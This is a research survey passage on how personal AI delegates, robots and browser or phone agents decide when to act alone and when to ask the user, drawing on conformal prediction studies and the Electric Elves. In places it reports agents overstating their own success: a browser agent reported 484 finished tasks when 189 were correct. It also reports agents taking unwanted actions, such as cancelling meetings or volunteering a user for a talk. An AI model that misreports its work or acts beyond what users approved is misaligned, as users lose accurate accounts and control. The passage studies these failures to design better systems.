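In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same twins to test whether they could predict who differs from the average. For 12 of the experiments, the researchers subtracted the average answer in each experimental condition from each person's answer, did the same with the twins' answers, and correlated the two sets of differences. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins tracked individual differences perfectly, and 0 that they carried no information about them.

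The median correlation was 0.028, and the correlation was below 0.10 in 10 of the 12 experiments. In an experiment on how the framing of a choice affects people, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well (0.94 standard deviations, against 0.76 for people), but their answers gave almost no indication of which people responded more strongly (the correlation was 0.003).

Wang and colleagues then asked newer models to predict how American partisans rate the two parties and how they think the other side rates them. This task is easier because a person's own party is directly relevant. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.222. Richer descriptions of the participants did not reliably improve the group-level predictions.

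These correlations probably understate what a delegate could achieve. Each is based on brief answers to an artificial scenario, where a person's own inconsistency limits how high any correlation can go. The twins also had none of the person's answers to similar scenarios, whereas Ana's delegate has 40 of her replies to invitations. But the reanalysis shows that a predictor can score 72% while capturing almost nothing about how one person differs from another.

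A delegate that has learned only what people usually do will be most confident about the most popular choices, so it will act without asking even when the user is an exception. Its error rate over all users will not reveal this problem. A simple check is to compare the delegate with a predictor that gives everyone the most common answer, since only the improvement over that predictor comes from knowing the user.

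### Training and calibrating on one user

*Conformal Prediction in Multi-User Settings* (Garcia-Ceja, Garcia-Banuelos and Jourdan, 2023), an early evaluation, compared ways of using a person's own data with conformal prediction. Its systems used movement sensors to recognise what people were doing and did not predict their choices. In the first data set, 16 people carried a phone while walking, jogging, sitting, standing or using stairs. The data covered six activities, with about 180 ten-second samples per person. All prediction sets had a target coverage of 95%.

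The table gives the results for a random forest, a predictor that combines many decision trees. The general model was trained and calibrated on other people's data. The user-calibrated model was trained on other people's data but calibrated on the user's, and the user-specific model was trained and calibrated on the user's data.

| Model | Set coverage | Average set size | Singletons | Wrong singletons |
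|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.8% | 1.39 | 66% | about 12% |
| User-calibrated | 96.3% | 2.04 | 40% | about 5% |
| User-specific | 97.6% | 1.71 | 70% | about 1% |

The last column is the error rate of a system that acts on sets with only one option. It is calculated from the paper's shares of sets with more than one option and sets with at least one wrong option. Every set with several options includes a wrong one, so subtracting the first share from the second gives the share of sets whose only option is wrong. The paper rounds its shares to two decimals, so each error rate could be off by up to about three percentage points.

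The general model missed its 95% coverage target because it treated a new person's movements as exchangeable with other people's, a mistake that hierarchical conformal prediction avoids. Calibrating on the user's data brought coverage back above the target and cut the error rate among single-answer prediction sets by more than half. The predictor was the same, so these gains came entirely from greater caution, which lowered the acting rate from 66% to 40%. Training on the user's data improved both the error rate and the acting rate.

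The drawback is that both models used a lot of data from each person. The user-specific model had roughly 108 samples per person for training and 36 for calibration, and the user-calibrated model had about 90 for calibration alone. A phone collects that many samples in about a quarter of an hour, but Ana's delegate has 40 answers after a month. The calibration and test samples also came from the same set of recordings, so the test involved little change over time.

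With the wrong predictor, prediction sets can meet their coverage guarantee and still be too large to be useful. When Garcia-Ceja and colleagues calibrated a nearest-neighbour method on each user's data, its sets included the correct activity 99.9% of the time but contained 5.97 of the 6 possible activities on average, so an assistant relying on them would almost never act.

### Confidence learned from a few comparisons

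Chatbot developers face a similar shortage of answers. They train reward models, which score possible replies by how much people would like them. A personal reward model scores replies for one user and learns from that user's choices between replies. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) presents a personal reward model that tracks its uncertainty about the user's preferences.

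Their system turns each comparison into an estimate of the user's taste, with a margin of uncertainty. It combines the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and the combined uncertainty shrinks as comparisons accumulate. It then measures how closely the user resembles each of several preference styles that it has learned from everyone, such as a taste for short or formal replies. When it predicts a new comparison, each style gives its own score difference between the two replies. The probability that the user prefers the first reply is

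σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)),

where m is the weighted average of the differences, v is their variance and σ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability. If m is 2 and the styles agree exactly, the probability is 88%. If they disagree with a variance of 4, it falls to 78%. A delegate using this formula would ask more often about cases where the styles close to the user point in different directions.

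To check whether the probabilities were accurate, the researchers grouped predictions of similar confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were right. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, for a single model shared by all users and for the personal model. PersonalLLM has simulated users, TL;DR contains judgements of summaries, and PRISM contains real people's ratings of conversations with chatbots, with an average of only 5.7 conversations per person.

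| Data | Shared model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| PRISM | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| TL;DR, 100 training comparisons per user | 13.5 | 7.6 |
| TL;DR, 150 training comparisons per user | 11.6 | 12.2 |

The improvement on PRISM is substantial, and it occurs with real people who have given few answers, which is when a delegate needs it. On TL;DR, with 150 comparisons per user, the improvement disappeared.

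But accurate probabilities don't make a user predictable. On PRISM, the personal model chose the right reply 61.8% of the time, against 60.1% for the shared one. The personal model's accuracy and average squared error imply that, if its probabilities were perfectly accurate, it could be at least 95% sure in at most about one comparison in ten. At Ana's prices, a delegate this good would have to ask about the other nine. On PersonalLLM, the accuracy was 95.3%, but the users are simulated and follow a formula.

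The gaps in the table also pool all users. If the model reports 80% confidence for everyone but is right 95% of the time for half of them and 65% of the time for the rest, the gap is zero even though the reported confidence is wrong for every user.

The model's measure of uncertainty also fails to separate varied tastes from a lack of data. In one of the paper's case studies, a user with consistent tastes but only three comparisons had an uncertainty of 0.75. Another user, whose ten comparisons were spread over five styles, had an uncertainty of 0.56. More questions would probably teach a delegate much more about the first user than about the second.

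### When a preference is uncertain or out of date

The experiments described so far compared a prediction with an answer that stayed fixed. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, published in October 2026, tested what language models do as the evidence about a preference changes. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) generated conversations with 250 invented users in five languages, 25,006 turns in all. In one, a user says she likes savoury food, later mentions exploring the local bakeries, and eventually says she has come to enjoy sweet things.

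The preference is established at first, then becomes uncertain, then is revised. An assistant can act on the old preference, ask for missing information, check whether the preference still holds, offer several options or adopt the new preference. To find out which response people want, the researchers had human annotators choose between replies in 500 conversations. They then tested eight models, first by having each model write its own reply and then by having it pick one of four replies, two of which were acceptable.

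| State of the preference | People who preferred acting on it | Models' own replies that were acceptable | Acceptable picks from four replies | Models' own replies that mainly acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.4% | 83.1% | 90.3% | 83% |
| Uncertain | 8.5% | 36.9% | 82.4% | 59% |
| Revised | 6.2% | 47.9% | 83.5% | 52% |

When the models wrote their own replies, the share of acceptable ones fell by 46 percentage points for uncertain preferences and by 35 points for revised preferences. Even the best model, GPT-5.4, reached only 62% and 68% respectively. The models mostly recognised a suitable reply when shown one, but kept acting on the old preference when they wrote their own.

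Better prompts didn't solve this. Supplying an accurate history of the user's preferences had almost no effect. Worked examples raised the share of acceptable responses by 4.7 points for revised preferences but lowered it by 3.4 points for established ones, so the models had become more cautious with both kinds. But when the prompt told the models which strategy to use, they followed the instruction in 95% of turns. This is a reason for a delegate to have a separate rejector decide whether to act or ask, and to use the language model only to write the reply or the question.

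Training helped more. On four smaller models, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the acceptable share from 48.0% to 55.5%. The share rose to 65.5% when training also rewarded the model for matching its internal choice of strategy to what people prefer in that state.

Language models played the users and judged the replies, although their judgements agreed well with human annotators'. The test was easier than a delegate's task in one respect, because the conversation contained the evidence of a change, whereas Ana may stop going to status meetings without telling anyone.

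#### Missing information and the price of an error

When a user's history contains nothing about the matter at hand, whether a system detects this can depend on how it stores the history. Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, asked systems about facts absent from the histories of 50 synthetic users. A model fine-tuned on each user's history detected that the fact was missing in 8.7% of cases, and otherwise tended to make up a plausible answer. A system that searched the history, and was instructed to report when it found nothing relevant, detected the absence in 99.0% of cases. With a similar instruction, the fine-tuned model reached 53.3%.

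However, the searching system was too cautious, giving the right answer for only 35.3% of the facts that the history did contain. The test is small and concerns facts, but a delegate fine-tuned on Ana's 40 answers may also tend to fill gaps with something plausible.

Language models also respond poorly to the size of the penalty for an error. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on factual and mathematical questions that they could answer or skip. A right answer earned 1 point, skipping earned nothing, and the prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 19, for example, Chow's rule is to answer only when confidence is above 95%. As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, the models hardly changed how often they skipped, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

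The researchers then applied the rule outside the models, using the confidence that each model had stated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this improved the scores of all ten models at high penalties, but every score remained below the zero that a model would get by skipping every question. The stated confidence was too high, with average gaps of 47 to 85 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and a user's routine choices are easier to predict than the answers to that exam, but a threshold outside the model still needs to be calibrated on the user's own answers.

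## Experiments with agents that act or ask

The digital twins filled in surveys, where a wrong answer did no harm. An agent that sorts food, taps buttons or fills a shopping cart can do damage if it guesses wrong, so its designers need a rule for when it should ask a person first.

### A robot that asks when several plans remain

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask. For example, someone might tell a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. In their system, KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and the options that meet a threshold set by conformal prediction form the prediction set. If the set contains only one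 option, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks the person to choose from the set, and the person stops the robot if the right option is missing.

Small risks add up over a task with several steps. If each of ten steps independently has a 5% chance of a set without the right option, the whole task fails about 40% of the time. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks. For each task, it records the lowest confidence that the model gave to the right option at any step. If those confidences were 70%, 40% and 90%, it records 40%. The threshold is calculated from these lowest values, and the robot applies it at every step of a new task. If the lowest confidence in a right option during the new task meets the threshold, the others do too, so every set contains the right option. The proof assumes that the person always answers correctly and that tasks are independent draws from one distribution.

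Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios and made the threshold strict enough for the guarantee to hold for 99% of possible calibration samples. In one test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items for an imaginary person who likes eggs and fruit and dislikes doughnuts. The language model received only some of these preferences. With a 75% target, the robot planned 76% of 50 tasks correctly and completed 74%. It asked for help at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of the tasks. With a simpler rule, which adds options until the model's raw confidences reach a set total, the robot planned the same share of tasks correctly but asked at 72% of steps. A robot that never asked completed 38% of the tasks.

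The success rate includes steps that the person chose, so it does not show how often the robot was wrong when it acted alone. A robot that always asked would meet any target success rate. If each task had three steps, and each failed plan failed because of one wrong step that the robot took alone, then 12 of about 63 unassisted steps were wrong, or 19%.

The guarantee holds with a weaker language model, but the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen test with an 85% target, GPT-3.5 met the target for correct plans but needed help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% for the original model. The guarantee also assumes that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. The real robot sometimes couldn't, so it completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks with the original model.

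### Asking only when the answer changes the action

*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) describes a method meant to reduce the number of questions a robot asks. The robot predicts what the person might intend, plans an action for each likely intention, and asks only if the actions differ. If it can't tell whether a bin is for vegetables or for all produce, it puts a carrot in that bin either way. Similarly, a delegate that expects Ana to decline a Friday call doesn't need to know whether the reason is a deadline or a trip.

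The method also adjusts how sharply the predictor's confidence separates the options. It tests many combinations of this setting and the threshold on 400 calibration scenarios and keeps those it can certify as safe. A designer can add a limit on how often the robot asks. If no combination meets both the safety requirement and this limit, the designer learns before deployment that the predictor isn't good enough.

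| Task | KnowNo: success | KnowNo: tasks with help | New method: success | New method: tasks with help | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through hallways, simulated | 87% | 58% | 86% | 27% | 59% |
| Moving around a home, simulated | 88% | 58% | 86% | 0% | 61% |
| Sorting household objects | 75% | 98% | 76% | 87% | 58% |
| Sorting with two arms | 75% | 93% | 75% | 85% | 40% |

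According to the paper's introduction, the robot needed 5% to 30% less help than with other methods, but according to the conclusion it needed 8% to 87% less. In the table, the robot asked in 8 to 58 percentage points fewer tasks than KnowNo did. In the simulated home, the new method never asked and succeeded 86% of the time, while a robot that always followed its best guess succeeded only 61% of the time. This is puzzling, because a set with one action would normally contain that same best guess. The sorting tasks are closer to a delegate's work, and in those the robot still needed help at least 85% of the time.

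The calibration scenarios combined randomly drawn surroundings with randomly drawn intentions. In the hallway test, a simulated driver picked one of five hallways at random, so the robot had no personal habit to learn. The theory allows for one kind of shift, which can occur when the robot's own wrong action puts it in a situation unlike the calibration data. To account for this, the limit on asking must increase by the permitted rate of wrong actions. If up to 15% of tasks may include a wrong action, a 30% limit on asking becomes 45%.

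### Requests the robot cannot carry out

A robot may understand a request and still be unable to do what the person wants. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) treats this case separately from ambiguous requests. The robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each with a learned simulator, and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, then assigns probabilities to these descriptions and to "none of the above". If the prediction set contains a single movement, the robot carries it out. If the set contains several options, the robot asks what the person meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to take over the controls and trains on the correction.

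The calibration data were 80 pairs of a scene and an instruction. Half the instructions were vague, such as "move the cup to a bin" when there were two bins. On this task, an earlier method that didn't measure its uncertainty succeeded in 80% of clear cases and 50% of ambiguous ones. Asking questions raised success in ambiguous cases to 65%, and training on the corrections raised it to 80%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials. The person intervened for about 6% of an average run, compared with 10% when people decided for themselves when to step in. Training changed the movements the robot could choose from, so Yuan and colleagues recalibrated it afterwards.

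When the researchers queried the vision-language model directly, it was often overconfident. Suppose the user asks for a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", and all ten candidate movements put it in the right-hand hole. The model tends to choose one of them without accounting for the possibility that the user is left-handed. The researchers therefore had the model first list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning. This helped the robot ask when it should, but the probabilities are still based on people in general, so a left-handed user benefits only because the model takes into account that some people are left-handed.

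Ana's delegate must also distinguish a wish that is unclear from one it can't carry out. If it can only accept or decline an invitation and she wants to propose another time, asking her to choose between those two replies is useless, so the delegate should leave the invitation to her.

### An agent that pauses for the user's choice

The robots' users were imaginary or followed a script, but *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from real requests. For one week, four blind or low-vision people used an existing browser agent for everyday tasks. The agent reported finishing 484 tasks, but annotators judged that it had done only 189 correctly. It had failed in 113, and in the other 182 it had made a choice that the user had left open, such as picking one of several equally cheap bottles of sparkling water. In follow-up interviews, participants had been unaware of the alternatives in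 95% of such cases, so an assistant that treats a user's silence as approval would have counted nearly all of these choices as correct.

Morae is an agent that pauses when the user has a choice to make. At every step, the language model GPT-4o writes questions about possible ambiguities, such as whether several products match the request, and answers them itself. If Morae finds an open choice, it collects the details the user needs to decide, then stops and presents the options. It has no confidence threshold and no statistical guarantee.

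The test used 256 tasks based on that week's requests. Half of the tasks included a choice for the user to make. The table compares Morae with OpenAI's Operator, a commercial agent of the time. The approximate figures are calculated from the paper's success rates, precision and recall.

| Outcome | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Choice to make: paused at the right step | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Choice to make: missed the pause | about 28% | about 35% |
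| Choice to make: paused too early | about 6% | about 14% |
| No choice to make: finished without pausing | 44.8% | 55.5% |
| No choice to make: paused needlessly | about 38% | about 22% |

Morae missed about 9 fewer choices than Operator but paused needlessly in about 21 more tasks. This is a good trade for Ana, who counts a wrong act as a loss of 20 units and a question as a loss of 1, because it avoids about 180 units of loss and adds about 21.

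Ten other blind or low-vision people then tried both agents and the original browser agent. They completed an average of 5.5 of nine tasks with Morae and 3.9 with Operator, and made more choices that matched their preferences with Morae. They also spent longer on each task with Morae, 129 seconds compared with 87. One participant was happy to let the agent continue alone but expected others to want more pauses. Morae applies the same rule to everyone, and Peng and colleagues propose a threshold for each user as future work. Their annotators also decided where a pause belonged without considering who the user was, although someone who always buys the lemon flavour doesn't need to hear about the others.

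### A calibrated limit on harmful steps

In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) add a calibrated threshold to agents that operate a phone. One model estimates the risk of each proposed tap or typed text, and the agent carries out the step if that estimate is below the threshold. For the remaining steps, a second model can ask the user to confirm, tell the agent to reconsider, or end the task.

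To set the threshold, the method takes n labelled steps and finds the loosest threshold at which

(harmful steps carried out + 1) / (n + 1)

is within the limit. With 40 cases and a 5% limit, it allows one harmful act, because 2/41 is 4.9%. Under exchangeability, this limits the average share of all steps that are both harmful and carried out. Feng and colleagues describe a 1% limit as meaning that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but the proof doesn't give that. As with Basu's method, the total includes the steps that the agent held back.

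In a test on 1,075 steps with a 5% limit, the agent carried out 90.0% of the steps under the calibrated threshold, including harmful steps that made up 2.4% of the total. Under a stricter fixed threshold, it carried out 85.8%, including harmful steps that made up 0.6% of the total. The calibrated threshold therefore raised the share of steps carried out by 4.2 percentage points and the share of harmful ones by 1.9 points, so about 44% of the additional steps were harmful. A limit on the average permits this as long as the other steps are safe enough. Chow's rule would have held back most of these additional steps unless an interruption was nearly as bad as the harm.

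The limit also stops applying when something else can release steps that the threshold held back. With the second model in use, the agent carried out 93.3% of steps, and harmful steps rose to 5.7% of the total, above the limit. The limit would also stop applying if a delegate asked Ana, got no reply and sent its best guess.

In the main comparison, the agent has a "goal achievement rate" of 79.8% on 150 tasks with a risk of harm, far above the other agents. The appendix defines this rate as the share of steps that the agent carries out, so an agent could score 100% by carrying out every step, including the harmful ones.

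People wrote these 150 tasks separately from the calibration data, which was generated automatically, so the test included a real distribution shift. The agent carried out harmful steps that made up 4.4% of all steps, below a 5% limit, but 5.3% of the steps it carried out, above that limit. The paper also defines weights to account for changes in which apps the user opens, but it doesn't claim that they restore the original guarantee. The labels mark whether a step is unsafe or violates the user's stated goal. An accidental bank transfer is harmful to almost anyone, but such labels can't show whether Ana wants to attend a meeting.

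### Asking when the answer is worth the question

A confidence threshold doesn't take into account how much a particular question would help. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, estimate this directly. Their system, REVOIR, works as follows:

1. A language model lists what the user might want and weights each possibility by how well it fits the conversation.
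2. For each question it might ask, the system simulates the user's answers, updates the weights after each one, and scores the best act it could then take.
3. It averages these scores and subtracts the cost of reading and answering the question.
4. It asks if the result is higher than the value of acting immediately.

If one question would remove all doubt and a wrong act can't be undone, this gives the same decision as Chow's rule. The two can differ when an answer gives only part of the information. Suppose Ana's delegate is 85% sure how to reply to an invitation, so the expected loss from replying is 3 units. It could ask whether she is busy that week, which would raise its confidence to 90% on average. That would reduce the expected loss from a wrong reply to 2 units, but asking adds a loss of 1, so the total is still 3. Under a rule that has the delegate ask until it is sure enough,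 it would ask anyway.

Whether to ask also depends on how easily a mistake can be corrected. If Ana could immediately reverse a wrong reply with a loss of 2 units and no other harm, replying at 85% confidence would have an expected loss of only 0.3 units. The delegate should then reply first and let her correct any mistake. When simulated users could correct answers in this way, REVOIR often found that asking had no advantage over acting.

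On a household planning benchmark, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6% better than a system that always asked. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that REVOIR succeeded more often, and with fewer questions, than the closest alternative to a threshold rule, which chooses questions by how much they reduce uncertainty.

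Language models simulated the users in these tests. The assistant's internal model of the user differed from the simulator, which made the tests somewhat more realistic. But REVOIR has no calibration step, so its decisions are only as good as the language model's estimates of what the user wants and how much each outcome matters.

### Learning when one person wants to be interrupted

A user may also have preferences about what the assistant asks and when. In 2006, Silvia Schiaffino and Analía Amandi used a calendar assistant to compare a confidence threshold with a profile of when each user wants to be interrupted. The two approaches can disagree. For example, Ana may want to see every client invitation, even when the delegate is 99% sure of her answer, but no internal invitations on the day of a deadline.

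*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that learns such preferences from each user's reactions. Coco watches the screen and decides when to offer help. It treats the timing as right if the user accepts an offer and wrong if the user dismisses it. Learning only from these reactions would favor staying silent, since silence produces no rejections, so Coco also searches its records for moments when the user got stuck or asked for help after it had stayed silent.

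Ten people used Coco for a week, and it adapted to each of them separately. The average F1 score for its timing rose from 0.199 to 0.515. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when most of Coco's offers are welcome and it misses few opportunities to help. The score probably leaves out some cases where a person wanted help but didn't ask. All ten people used the adapting version, so the rise could have come from Coco's learning, changes in how they used it, or both.

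The paper also tested four invented personas. With one of the models, adaptation more than doubled the average score across personas, but the gains were uneven. The score rose from 0.15 to 0.74 for an eager persona and stayed at about 0.29 for a reserved one, so a user who resembles the reserved persona would have gained nothing.

### What a guarantee over scenarios tells one user

The table shows where each system got its data and what changes the tests included.

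| Study | Data used to set the rule | Whose preferences | Shift tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 400 sampled scenarios | Written into the scenarios | None |
| Lidard and colleagues | 400 sampled scenarios | Drawn at random | None, though the proof allows for the robot's own errors |
| Yuan and colleagues | 80 scenes with instructions | Written into the instructions | The robot's own retraining, with recalibration |
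| Peng and colleagues | Tasks from four users, labelled by annotators | Real requests, but the same pause rule for everyone | None |
| Feng and colleagues | Recorded steps, labelled for harm | None | Separately written tasks |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | No calibration data | Played by a language model | A simulator unlike the assistant's model of the user |
| Shao and colleagues, study with people | Each user's own reactions | Each person's own | Everyday use for a week |

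None of the four systems that used a calibrated threshold was calibrated on data from the one person it would serve, and none was tested with a person whose preferences changed after calibration.

A guarantee over scenarios still limits how many users can have a high failure rate if the scenarios come from a random sample of real users who all count equally. If the average failure rate is at most 15%, then at most 30% of users can have a failure rate of 50% or more, because a larger share would push the average above 15%. If the average is at most 5%, that share is at most 10%. Ana can't tell from this whether she is one of them. The robot studies don't establish such a limit for real users, because the researchers chose how often each preference appeared.

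KnowNo's targets are loose enough that one user could get a similar guarantee from her own data. At 99% confidence, a 75% target needs 17 calibration tasks and an 85% target needs 29. Ana's 40 answers would be enough for either target if each invitation counted as one task, the delegate had learned to predict from other people's data, and her habits stayed the same. But for the 85% target, the threshold would be set by the one answer to which the delegate had given the lowest probability, so it might ask about most invitations. The guarantee would also count every invitation she answered herself as a success, so it couldn't replace the 59 acts without an error needed to certify her 5% limit.

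## What happened in deployed assistants

Most of the agents in those experiments got their rules from scenarios or from many people's data. With the calendar assistants of the 1990s, however, each user had a separate copy that learned only from that user.

CAP, the Calendar Apprentice, was among the first assistants that people used every day. In 1994, Tom Mitchell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described about five user-years of experience with it. *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) discusses an earlier stage of the project, in which the software predicted details such as a meeting's location, duration and day of the week. CAP's accuracy fell when a new semester changed its users' routines, and recovered as it learned from new meetings. It could recover because it only made suggestions, and the user confirmed or corrected each one,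 so it always received the right answer. A delegate that acts alone often doesn't receive that feedback.

### Thresholds that the user sets

Kozierok and Maes built a scheduling agent at MIT that could also act without asking. It recorded 32 details about each invitation and what the user did with it. When a new invitation arrived, the agent found the five most similar ones, used them to predict an action and calculated its confidence in the prediction. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes two thresholds for this confidence. Above the "tell-me" threshold the agent suggested the action, and above the higher "do-it" threshold it carried the action out. The user set both thresholds for each type of action, and could choose a higher "do-it" threshold for actions that were hard to reverse.

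The confidence is

(1 − (a/k)/b) × s,

where a is the distance to the most similar past case with the predicted action, k is the number of close cases with that action, b is the distance to the nearest case with a different action, and s is roughly the share of the five cases that are similar enough to count. Suppose Ana accepted four of the five, the nearest at a distance of 2, and declined one at a distance of 6. The confidence is then 1 − (2/4)/6, or 92%. If only one past invitation is similar enough to count, the confidence can't exceed about 20% when she accepted it. The formula therefore gives low confidence for unfamiliar invitations as well as ambiguous ones.

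But 92% here is not a probability of being right, so Ana can't calculate her "do-it" threshold from how much harm an error would do and how much a question would bother her. Kozierok and Maes planned to help users choose a threshold by showing them a graph of past predictions, with the confidence of each and whether it was right. This is an informal kind of calibration that doesn't account for chance in a small sample.

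The agents were tested on several months of invented meetings for a professor, her director and six students. Over time they made far fewer wrong predictions, and their confidence in the wrong ones stayed low. Tests with real users were still to come.

The agent also keeps a report of everything it has done alone. It adds an action to its examples only after the user has approved it, so silence doesn't count as approval. The drawback is that the user has to read the report.

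### Doing nothing, asking or acting

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. It used expected utility to set the thresholds between these three choices.

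Suppose the user's loss is 5 units from an unwanted calendar window, 1 from a question, and 3 from not getting help they wanted. If p is the probability that the user wants help, the expected loss is 3p for doing nothing, 1 for asking, and 5 × (1 − p) for acting. LookOut should therefore do nothing when p is below 33%, ask between 33% and 80%, and act above 80%. The upper threshold follows Chow's rule. The lower one exists because users can always open the calendar themselves, so doing nothing is fairly harmless. Users could change the utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

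If the user didn't answer a question, LookOut waited for a time that depended on p and then withdrew without acting. When it did act, it left a draft that the user could edit before saving. In manual mode, it could show a red check mark whenever it would have acted, so a cautious user could see what it would do before letting it act. A delegate could collect calibration data in the same way. Horvitz gives no figures for how often LookOut was right.

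### The Electric Elves

The Electric Elves were a team of software agents at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each member of a research group had an agent called Friday, which could order lunch, delay or cancel a meeting, volunteer its user for a talk and tell colleagues that the user would be late. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, who all used the system themselves, describe it in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002).

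The first version used two decision trees, which are sets of if-then rules learned from examples. For each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do. It also asked whether the user wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. The answers to the first question trained a prediction tree, and the answers to the second trained a permission tree. If the permission tree's output was yes, Friday acted on the prediction tree's output. Otherwise it asked the user. The permission tree was the rejector, but it was trained on which decisions users were willing to delegate, not on how accurate the predictions were.

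At first, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues gathered in the meeting room and wasted their time, because no reply came from the missing person's agent. The researchers then added a time limit, so that Friday acted by itself if the user hadn't answered within five minutes. When the agents began to run around the clock, there were several serious failures:

- Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
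- Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, because the time limit forced it to act on a wrong prediction.
- One agent delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It applied its learned rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give. It had generalised from a few examples, and the time limit then made it act.

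A shortage of examples contributed to the meeting with the director and the unwanted talk. Scerri and colleagues think the trees might eventually have learned suitable rules, but only from a very large amount of data.

The trees also ignored how much harm an error would do. They treated cancelling a meeting with the director like any other action, although Chow's rule would require far more confidence for that than for a short delay. A rule that weighs the harm of one decision at a time could still have led to the repeated delays. Each five-minute delay may seem minor, but 50 of them add up to about four hours, and one long delay would have been much less annoying.

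Because of the time limit, Friday acted alone when the user didn't answer, even though the permission tree had reserved those cases for the user. In Ana's example, 13 of her delegate's 15 wrong guesses are among the 40 invitations it asks about. If she doesn't answer a quarter of these questions and the delegate sends its best guess instead, it sends 10 more replies, about 3 of them wrong. Its error rate when acting rises from 3.3% to about 7.5%, which is over her limit.

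### Planning for an unanswered question

Scerri and colleagues replaced the trees with a planner that compares whole sequences of steps. Friday might ask the user, delay the meeting by 15 minutes if no answer comes, ask again and only then decide alone. To compare such plans, the planner uses four quantities:

- how good the user's decision and Friday's own decision are likely to be;
- how likely the user is to answer by a given time;
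- how quickly the cost of keeping others waiting grows;
- how much it costs to delay the meeting.

Users took about five minutes on average to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. They took about two days to decide whether to give a talk.

Friday should stop waiting when the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the benefit of getting the user's decision. If Ana's delegate is 85% sure of a reply, her answer would prevent an expected loss of 3 units. The delegate should keep waiting if further delay is likely to cause a loss of 2 units, but decide by itself if the delay is likely to cause a loss of 4.

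The table gives the expected value of three plans in the researchers' model, where higher is better. The user participates actively in the small meeting and passively in the large one.

| Situation | Act at once | Ask, then act | Ask, delay, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Small meeting, user away | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | 30.7 | 30.7 |
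| Large meeting, user away | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Asking first is usually about twice as good as acting at once, but it has no advantage when many people are waiting for someone who is unlikely to answer soon. Asking and then waiting indefinitely is always the worst plan, with a value of −277 even in the best case.

The working version was a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning under uncertainty. It divided each meeting into about 2,800 possible states and calculated the best action in each. Wrongly cancelling a meeting carried a large penalty, so Friday asked before cancelling. The penalty for delaying a meeting grew with each delay, which effectively ruled out a fourth. When the user didn't answer and Friday's own guess was poor, it could delay the meeting to gain time.

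When the researchers raised the penalty for a delay in their tests, Friday unexpectedly asked more often at first and then less often. It needed the user most when the penalty was moderate, because it could risk a mistake when the penalty was small and confidently rule out a delay when the penalty was very large.

Users could also impose hard constraints. Some forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime, and others required them to ask in particular situations. The planner found the best plan that satisfied these constraints. Such constraints work from the first day, need no calibration data and don't depend on the user's habits staying the same. They limit what an agent may do, but not how often its permitted actions are wrong.

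### Seven months of daily use

Ten people used the Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, after the planner had replaced the trees. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were late or didn't take place, and the agents usually made at least half of these changes on their own. None of the four failures happened again. The remaining mistakes were mostly questions the agents asked a few minutes too early.

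This is good evidence that the planner was better than the trees, but it doesn't establish an error rate for any user. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that subjective feedback makes it hard to tell whether a decision was the best one. Some users also had fewer than 20 meetings, which is too few to certify a low error rate even if their agents had made no mistakes.

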